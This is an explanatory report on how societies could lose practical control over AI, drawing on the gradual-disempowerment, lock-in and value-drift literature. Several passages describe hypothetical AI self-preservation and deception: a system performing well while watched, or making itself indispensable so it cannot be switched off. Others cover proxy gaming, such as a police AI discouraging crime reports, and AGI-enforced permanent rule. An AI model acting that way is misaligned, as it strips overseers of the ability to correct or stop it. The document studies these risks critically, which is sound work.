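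Software seems more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by causing a different disaster, or by preventing people from responding to one, than by failing on its own. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood their forces down. If the same AI model had interpreted the sensor data and advised the officers, one error might have made both the interpretation and the advice wrong. A society that could survive either a long computer failure or a severe pandemic might not survive both at once, because it would need its computers to make and distribute a vaccine.

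Permanent harm is easier to explain if the software keeps working than if it stops. A system that has stopped cannot prevent people from building a replacement, even if that takes a long time. A system that still runs the factories, payments and police might prevent them from doing so for as long as they were unable to overrule it.

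## Could people lose the practical power to overrule AI systems or switch them off?

A machine can have a working off switch that nobody can use without causing unacceptable harm. The people in charge would still have the legal right to stop it, but that right would give them little practical power. Critics of computers worried about this decades before modern AI.

### Computers that nobody could remove

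In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described the huge programs that governments and armed forces were starting to rely on, including some that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had patched these programs together over many years, and most of them had moved on by the time the programs came into use. By then nobody could say exactly what rules a program followed or safely change them, since any large change might stop the whole program from working.

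His everyday example was the operating systems of large computers, which nobody liked but too many people depended on. He feared that they would pass from one generation to the next and keep growing. He was partly right, since descendants of IBM's OS/360, a mainframe operating system from the 1960s, still run in banks today. But most people now use computers with quite different operating systems, which spread without anyone having to switch the mainframes off.

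In *Eliza's World*, Carr (2008) quotes a broader version of the argument from Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum points out that American society did not need computers to survive after the Second World War. It became dependent on them only after government and business had eagerly adopted them and reorganised around them. He admits it is almost a tautology that nobody can remove a part once everything else depends on it, but he thinks it worth stating because people who introduce computers may not realise that the commitment is irreversible.

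Kevin Kelly, a writer and former editor at Wired, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage, which still made sense. Printing also became indispensable, and Kelly thinks people are better off for it, so he sees no reason to fear a technology just because nobody can give it up. That is a good answer to the passage taken on its own, but people who depend on printing still decide what to print, while people who depend on software that makes decisions may lose some of their ability to decide otherwise.

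### Drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a bleaker version to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which quotes a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but sees some merit in the reasoning.

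In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Society meanwhile grows more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then, they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without people choosing to hand over power or machines trying to seize it.

Switching AI off would amount to "suicide" only if people had to do it all at once. A government with ten years could train people to take over and remove AI from one industry at a time. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 took months and disrupted little, according to the official account, although other AI models took over the work. But a society can lose the practical power to switch AI off well before doing so would kill everyone. This happens if no government would accept the harm, or if the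 reason for switching off is too urgent to wait ten years.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kaczynski's passage does not explain why machines that make better decisions would stop serving the people who depend on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the machines to turn against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

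1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and cooperation.
3. AI will take over much of that work, because companies and states that refuse to use it will fall behind those that do.
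4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will also be better at it.
5. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
6. People could therefore lose so much influence that they can never regain it, and might even struggle to feed themselves.

The second step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the most original. They think that companies' and states' need for people has protected people more than they realise, because nobody has ever seen a society without that need. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies sell to people who earn wages, many of them by helping to produce things other people buy. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs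 police officers who will obey.

The 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike shows how much the protection depends on workers being hard to replace. About 13,000 controllers stopped work that August. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the strikers lost because the government could manage without them.

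For the fourth step, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. These governments can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one as it grew rich. This suggests that institutions formed early can survive the loss of one of their original supports. The test is imperfect because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

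Retired people are also a difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them relatively well, largely because they vote. Legal rights can evidently outlast economic usefulness, at least for part of the population. A defender could reply that the state still needs the cooperation of workers and soldiers, who live among pensioners and expect to grow old themselves. Evidence from existing countries can't settle this, because every country has needed at least some of its citizens.

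People may not notice the loss for a long time. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while ordinary people's share of spending falls from 100% to 20%. They can spend twice as much as before, so most of them are probably content. But whoever controls the other 80% can outspend them four to one and outbid them for land and energy, whose supply has not grown tenfold. Kulveit and colleagues call this first stage *relative disempowerment*, in which people get richer while losing influence. It becomes *absolute disempowerment* when people can no longer afford necessities or secure basic freedoms.

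### Where path dependence comes in

Expectations alone can start the process. A student who thinks that AI will soon read every X-ray has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist. If enough students reason this way, hospitals will have too few radiologists and will need the AI, even if it turns out worse than the students expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. Similarly, in a market with increasing returns, a technology can win because buyers expect it to.

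The fifth step adds a second kind of feedback. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which can lead to laws and public attitudes that let them replace more workers. This kind of influence doesn't require AI. The tobacco industry used lobbying and advertising to influence governments and public opinion for decades.

Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Poverty falls, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. The payments may still be much better than poverty, but they make it more important that citizens can remove a bad government, and citizens have lost one way of putting pressure on it.

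Culture affects whether people would want to take back control. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology without human followers. In everyday life, if most friendships, news and entertainment come to involve AI, a person who avoids it will miss a growing part of social life, which is another case of increasing returns.

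People can escape ordinary lock-in if they pay enough, but gradual disempowerment could be irreversible because it would take away their means of escape. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike, and a government with automated police and soldiers need not fear that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance might also detect a protest before it began. Past tyrannies often fell or changed because they needed people's cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove that need.

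The claim of irreversibility therefore depends mostly on the last stage, when AI has replaced nearly everybody, including the security forces. It is much less convincing for the stages before that. Suppose a country's electricity grid once needed 50,000 workers and now needs 500. Those 500 can still cut the power, and each of them matters far more than before, although a government would also find it easier to watch or bribe 500 people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a permanent loss of influence might happen, but they cannot say how close it is, and they leave the thresholds beyond which people could not recover as a question for future research.

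### Does it take misaligned AI?

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than those of the people it is supposed to serve. Much research on AI risk tries to prevent misalignment, but preventing it would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a perfectly obedient AI can help a company's owner dismiss staff and lobby the government. Other accounts of a slow loss of control differ on this point.

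Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two kinds of failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving measurable goals, which often differ from what people want. For example, a police department might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and succeed partly by discouraging victims from reporting them. As AI gets better at producing good figures, people find it harder to tell that anything is wrong. This is a mild form of misalignment, in which the systems do what people rewarded them for.

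Christiano's second failure involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training might produce them by accident, since a system that wants to keep its position has good reason to perform well while people are watching. A war, natural disaster or large cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, as some systems stopped cooperating and others found it to their advantage to do the same. By then, society would rely on so much automation that it could not recover from losing it all at once. This scenario requires such dependence, because a society that could still function without the failed systems would replace them.

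Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives misaligned AI a smaller role. A *robust agent-agnostic process* keeps going no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest walk on and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

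Critch applies this to companies that use AI to automate their management. The most automated companies make deals faster, so others have to copy them or fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and eventually need no human staff. People are happy at first because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and the goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. In the end, the companies use up or destroy something that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water or oxygen.

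Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. By the time people want to stop the companies, governments would have to fight a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way because they share the same competitive pressure, which would remain even if people stopped one company or aligned one AI system.

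The weakest part of the story is its ending. Shareholders and customers need oxygen too, so AI that did what they wanted would presumably warn them and change course. Two explanations could answer this objection. The AI might be misaligned, and Critch does describe the companies' real goals as the opaque product of early training for business success. Or the owners might act like buyers of a hazardous technology, each ignoring the danger to everyone else, in which case the outcome could be disastrous even if every AI obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control after human-level AI arrives and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement that no existing data could confirm or refute.

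Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually weaken society and aggravate one another, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This does not require any AI system to seek power. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument and assumes that no AI agents with unlimited ambitions exist. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out ways in which AI might help, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

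Accumulative risk ends in collapse, so one objection is that survivors might rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this objection because the institutions in their account keep working without people.

| Account | How people lose control | Does the AI have to be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No |
| Christiano's first failure | AI improves what people measure instead of what they want | Yes, mildly |
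| Christiano's second failure | AI systems seek influence, then stop cooperating together | Yes |
| Critch | Competition between automated companies crowds people out | Not necessarily |
| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms build up until a shock causes collapse | No |

### How dependence protects a misaligned system

Even where misaligned AI is the main danger, dependence makes the AI harder to stop. Suppose officials suspect, but cannot be sure, that the AI running a country's hospitals and food deliveries is misaligned. If it is misaligned and they leave it on, a million people will die. If they switch it off, the disruption will kill 10,000 people whether or not they were right.

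Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, H the deaths if officials leave a misaligned system running, and S the deaths from switching it off. Switching off saves lives on average when

p × H > S, or p > S / H

At first, switching the system off would kill 10,000 people, while leaving it on would kill 1,000,000 if it is misaligned, so a shutdown is justified if officials think misalignment is more than 1% likely. Ten years later, fewer hospital staff can work without the AI, and switching it off would kill 300,000 people, which raises the threshold to 30%. Evidence that makes misalignment 10% likely would have justified a shutdown in the first year but no longer does, although the AI is exactly as dangerous as before. If a misaligned system could kill everybody, the threshold would be much lower, but it would still rise thirtyfold as dependence grows.

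Officials would probably wait even longer than this calculation recommends, because the deaths from a shutdown would be visible and nobody could prove that it had prevented a disaster. People still argue about whether the year 2000 software repairs, which killed nobody, were necessary.

A misaligned AI system that could plan ahead would have a reason to make itself useful, take on more work and encourage managers to let staff go, because this would make it harder to switch off. A well-behaved system might do the same, so this behavior would not reveal the misalignment. Even without such planning, if people remove the systems that are easy to remove and keep the rest, the remaining systems will be hard to stop, whatever their aims.

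### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people are far too passive in the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He says both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that counteracts it, in which people see what is happening, organise and fight back.

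People have often destroyed machines they opposed. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard account of the farm labourers' revolt, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

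Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI can change society before the AI exists, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank by making its customers withdraw their money. He calls a sudden change of this kind a *social singularity*. A prediction that people will lose power to AI might frighten them into preventing it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a worldwide loss of control less likely. A region that kept people in charge could show the others that it was possible.

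Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, and whether the state, the economy and culture could keep each other in check. They argue these checks may fail. But they say very little about strikes, new political parties or civil conflict, except that an automated security force could suppress an uprising. Jedlička is right that a great deal could happen before such a force exists. He also admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt began.

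By 2026 Americans had become uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll AP-NORC published in October, found that 64% held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys that all support that conclusion. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

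Disapproval of AI is weak evidence that people will resist it, because people often use things they disapprove of. More than half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally, so many of them must also be among those who think it is developing too fast. This need not be hypocrisy, since a worker who stops using AI on principle may fall behind colleagues without slowing its development.

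School bans are better evidence because they change what people do. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the country's two largest school districts. If the bans work, more children will learn to write and calculate without AI, which would directly reduce dependence on it. But pupils can still use AI at home, and a district can lift a ban as easily as it imposed one.

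Others have gone to court. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over the material used to train AI. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them, and so has an interest in their success. Such cases can make AI more expensive and win authors payment or control over their work, but those wins do not in themselves keep anyone's job in human hands. In early September the US government filed a statement in one case, supporting the companies' position that training on copyrighted works is fair use. A single filing proves little, but it is the kind of state support that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to attract.

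The clearest success came in 2023, when American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months and won an agreement that studios could not require them to use AI. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts. Their victory is evidence against the view that the public is passive, but it also supports the claim that people's influence depends on being needed. If so, resistance is most likely to succeed before AI can replace the people who resist, which is also when the danger is hardest to prove.

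### Can competition defeat resistance?

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the hope that people will resist by arguing that whoever does will be at a disadvantage. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Suppose that two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI and grows by 3% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 6%. After 25 years, the second economy is about twice as large as the first. Voters in the cautious country may start to question the limits, and the other country can afford a much larger army.

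The strength of this pressure depends on who is competing. A school district does not go bankrupt when its neighbours use more AI, which may be why schools could act before companies did. An insurer that rehired hundreds of claims assessors would soon lose customers to cheaper rivals. Countries are somewhere in between. Many are half as rich as their neighbours and still govern themselves, so slower growth alone does not force a country to give up its rules. Military competition puts more pressure on them, because a country that loses a war can lose its power to make rules at all.

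Competition can also favour human control. A hospital that can explain its decisions and overrule its software may attract patients and pay less for insurance. But customers rarely see how much human judgement goes into a service, and they have little reason to pay for trained people who mainly benefit society as a whole.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Another objection is that all these accounts expect society to change too quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI could transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of this transformation more than progress in AI will. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Many AI company chiefs take only the potential seriously. Kapoor and colleagues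 want to take both seriously, and announced a research organisation to do so.

Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed a great deal without acting like a new species. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its invention.

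The surveys from 2026 partly support them, since most firms still use AI for much less than it can do. But businesses have also adopted AI faster than they predicted, and the Pentagon has been pressing its staff to use it. Even slow institutions can change quickly when their leaders think a rival is ahead.

Slow change would give people time to notice problems, elect governments that took them seriously and keep training the experts they turned out to need. But it would not by itself change the direction, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. Slow change may also be harder to resist, because each step is small and few people remember how things worked before. The habits that delay the adoption of AI would also delay its removal later, as the Post Office's long reluctance to give up Horizon suggests.

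Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They also consider alignment only one of many defences and think that resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, is the most neglected. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore partly about how quickly AI will be adopted and partly about whether institutions will keep serving people in the meantime, and evidence that adoption is slow addresses only the first question.

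### Who would decide to hand over control?

In late November 2026, the leaders of AI companies publicly disagreed about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

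Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and government goodwill, so none of their leaders had much to gain by defending a transfer of power.

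Amodei's distinction is useful and easy to apply to a car, but harder to apply to a government office. Suppose a welfare agency delegates its cases to AI step by step, as the imaginary health insurer did with its claims, and eventually has the AI draft new rules too. Each step looks like completing a task. Ministers still sign the rules, and Parliament can still reject them, but after twenty years perhaps nobody in the ministry or Parliament can explain how a different set of rules would work.

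A promise never to hand over power does not prevent people from losing the practical ability to overrule AI systems, because nobody ever decides to hand it over. To find out whether ministers are still in charge, somebody would have to check whether they ever reject the AI's drafts and whether the agency could keep working if they did.

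## Could AI make an early choice last for centuries?

Lock-in has so far been temporary. Germany closed its reactors, ARPANET's managers replaced their protocol, and even QWERTY is only about 150 years old. Emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies unchanged have failed too. It is reasonable to expect that the choices people make about AI this decade will also stop mattering within a few centuries. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, tries to answer the objection that all such effects "wash out". Whether its answer works depends mostly on how likely an arrangement is to end in any given year.

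### The arithmetic of persistence

If an arrangement has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Its *half-life*, the time by which it is as likely as not to have ended, is about 0.693 / h.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
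| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

An arrangement with a 1% chance of ending each year will probably outlast most of the people who set it up, but it has almost no chance of lasting a millennium.

The yearly chance of collapse combines many causes. Imagine a regime with a 0.9% chance each year of falling to internal causes, such as a revolt or a disputed succession, and a 0.1% chance of foreign conquest. Removing every internal cause would raise the regime's half-life from 69 years to 693, but the risk of conquest would keep it from rising further. Anyone arguing that AI could make something permanent therefore has to address every cause.

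Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), lists the main reasons societies change. Powerful people die, and new generations hold different values. Governments cannot see or control everything that happens in their territory. Droughts and other natural events upset their plans. Elected governments usually want to improve things rather than keep them as they are. Other societies may also attack. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks advanced technology could remove or greatly weaken all of these except the last, but he describes his case as underdeveloped.

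### How AI could hold an institution in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest technical case that AI could make an early choice last for centuries or longer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work that people can. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

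MacAskill explains the argument by imagining a single dominant power, which might be a country, an alliance or a company, that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
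3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals as they learned.

For centuries, people have been able to preserve a constitution's text by copying it, but each generation of judges interprets the same words differently. An AGI could preserve an interpreter along with the text. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

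Error correction protects the copies by inspecting them regularly and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. As with the ten services that ran separate software, these figures assume independent failures. An attacker who could reach every store could corrupt all the copies, however many there were.

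The method also corrects only departures from the original. If the first AGI had misunderstood the constitution, all its copies would share the misunderstanding, and each check against the original would confirm it. An early mistake could therefore become permanent even if every safeguard worked as intended.

The argument only works for an institution without serious outside rivals, because copies can't stop a foreign army, however many there are. MacAskill suggests that two powers could instead bind themselves by a treaty that AI would enforce in both countries. Each would have to verify that the other's police and military AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI models work than anyone has now.

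### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill adds other ways people might gain more control over the future. One is immortality. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police. Another is the design of new beings. Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose those of their children. A dictator would have little need to monitor citizens who were designed to approve of him. People might also alter their own minds. For example, a zealot might make his faith immune to evidence.

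Other developments would reduce disruption. At *technological maturity*, when society has discovered nearly everything it could, no invention would be left to upset the existing order. Defence might also become much easier than attack, particularly between star systems, so whoever settled a system first could keep it. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

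These proposals are speculative, but rulers would not need all of them at once. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether the government lasts depends on how its risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten of them, which takes about 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If its chance of falling halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill describes ways to make each period safer than the last, but the risk might not shrink that fast.

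Overall, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of a third reduces the typical distance from the average by only about 18%, so even MacAskill expects most of the uncertainty to remain. The one-third figure is a judgement, not the result of a calculation.

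### From technology to institutions and values

The word "lock-in" has three meanings here. *Technological lock-in* fixes the tools people use, and *institutional lock-in* fixes who makes decisions and under what rules. *Value lock-in*, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Value lock-in can persist even when switching would be easy, because those actors are very unlikely to want to change course.

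One kind can exist without the others. QWERTY has never determined what anybody types, and the US Constitution has survived the replacement of nearly every technology its authors used. For dependence on AI to turn into something permanent, several further things would have to happen. In the case of a welfare agency, they might be these:

1. The agency can no longer process claims without AI.
2. The AI applies the rules itself, so that changing a rule means changing the AI.
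3. Each new model has to reproduce the old one's decisions, so the rules survive when the agency replaces the model.
4. The people with authority over the agency no longer want different rules, or cannot get the AI to follow them.
5. No rival, election or disaster forces a change for a very long time.

The first three steps require nothing unusual. An insurer that tests a new model on old claims and treats every difference as a possible fault is already teaching the new model to decide as the old one did. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an institution's dependence can keep an AI process going even if no single model runs continuously or has a goal of preserving itself. Changing suppliers often would therefore not prevent the third step. AI may also help old organisations survive by letting established companies stay competitive for longer, a concern one specialist raises in *Expert Assessment*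 (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks.

The fourth step is much harder. A parliament can change welfare rules whatever the software does, provided its decisions are still carried out. Gradual disempowerment is one account of how it might lose that power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a faster route, in which AGI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Carvalho presents this as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but severe outcome. Even then, the new institutions would have to be more durable than the democracies they replaced.

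### Could assistants fix people's values?

The fourth step could also happen because people stop wanting anything different. Assistants that take part in daily decisions might misread what their users care about and steer them towards simpler goals that are easier to optimise. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls this *value collapse*. Assistants might also keep users attached to their old values.

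Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the second possibility. In their simulations, each of 1,000 people has a personal assistant that learns the person's values and pulls the person back towards what it has learned. Circumstances keep changing, and with them the values that would serve people best. If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, people end up behind them by

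lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the assistant's influence on its user, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. With v at 0.002 and w at 0.05, the paper's default settings, the formula gives:

| Assistant | α | λ | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | Any | 0.04 |
| Moderate influence, slow updating | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
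| Strong influence, slow updating | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Strong influence, fast updating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

An influential assistant with an outdated picture of its user makes the lag six times as long as it would be without an assistant. But the lag stops growing, and values then change as fast as circumstances do. After a sudden shock, people with influential assistants stayed badly adapted throughout a 150-step simulation, although the equations imply that they would eventually have caught up. The model is therefore evidence that AI could delay changes in values, but not that it could prevent them permanently. It also treats any lag as a loss, even when society is becoming more cruel and keeping old values would do good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social changes can be a moral necessity.

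### Beliefs that return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that beliefs could become fixed for the whole population at once. Language models learn people's beliefs from their writing and ratings, repeat those beliefs to them, and then learn them again from what people write next.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, combines them with the AI's estimate and reports the result, from which the AI forms its next estimate. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same measurements again. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group reaches the truth if

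(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, it becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer. The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip between the people and the AI. At 0.5, an old measurement counts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times in total, and new measurements soon outweigh it. At 1.1, it counts more than 100 times as much after 50 round trips, so early errors outweigh everything learned since. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold. A chatbot with millions of users may still stay below it, because the chatbot may give each user far less weight.

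Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small OpenAI model. One copy played 100 people who discussed four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, including whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised their views and reported back to them. On all four topics, opinion converged near one extreme, and eight runs gave similar results. But the same model played everybody, the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and nobody received new evidence.

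The real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in users' messages and measured how varied those ideas were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and faster after each switch to a model trained on newer data.

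The first prediction had mixed support. On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The second prediction had stronger support. The main measure showed a significant downward turn at all three switches, though some other measures gave conflicting results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

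Three dates are very few, and anything else that changed around the same time could have affected the results. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone might use it mainly for homework one month and for politics the next. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Even a proven fall in variety would not show that beliefs had become impossible to change. A year later, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) still described the full loop, in which more uniform human writing trains the next model, as unstudied.

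Newer work suggests that the AI's design matters a great deal. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single AI that learns from everybody's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI retrains too quickly, no way of weighting different people's views reliably improves what society learns, because the AI keeps absorbing opinions it has just influenced. Slower retraining makes improvement possible, and using separate systems for particular communities or topics helped in every setting the paper considered. Tomašev and colleagues favour fast updating, but they model a personal assistant that follows one user, not a shared system that learns from everyone.

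Developers may also be able to weaken the loop directly. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to discount reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In simulated exchanges, this reduced feedback-driven drift by 65% to 77% on average in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. Including people may help too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of only AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while groups that included people kept more of it.

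### Feasible is not the same as likely

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes.

Finnveden and colleagues' design keeps checking later versions against the original, so it does not rely on immortality alone. But Hanson's examples show that an institution that lasted for a million years would face the difficulty of adapting to circumstances its founders never imagined while keeping their goals exactly as they were. Reloading the original would reveal its goals, but it might not provide useful guidance about a world it did not understand.

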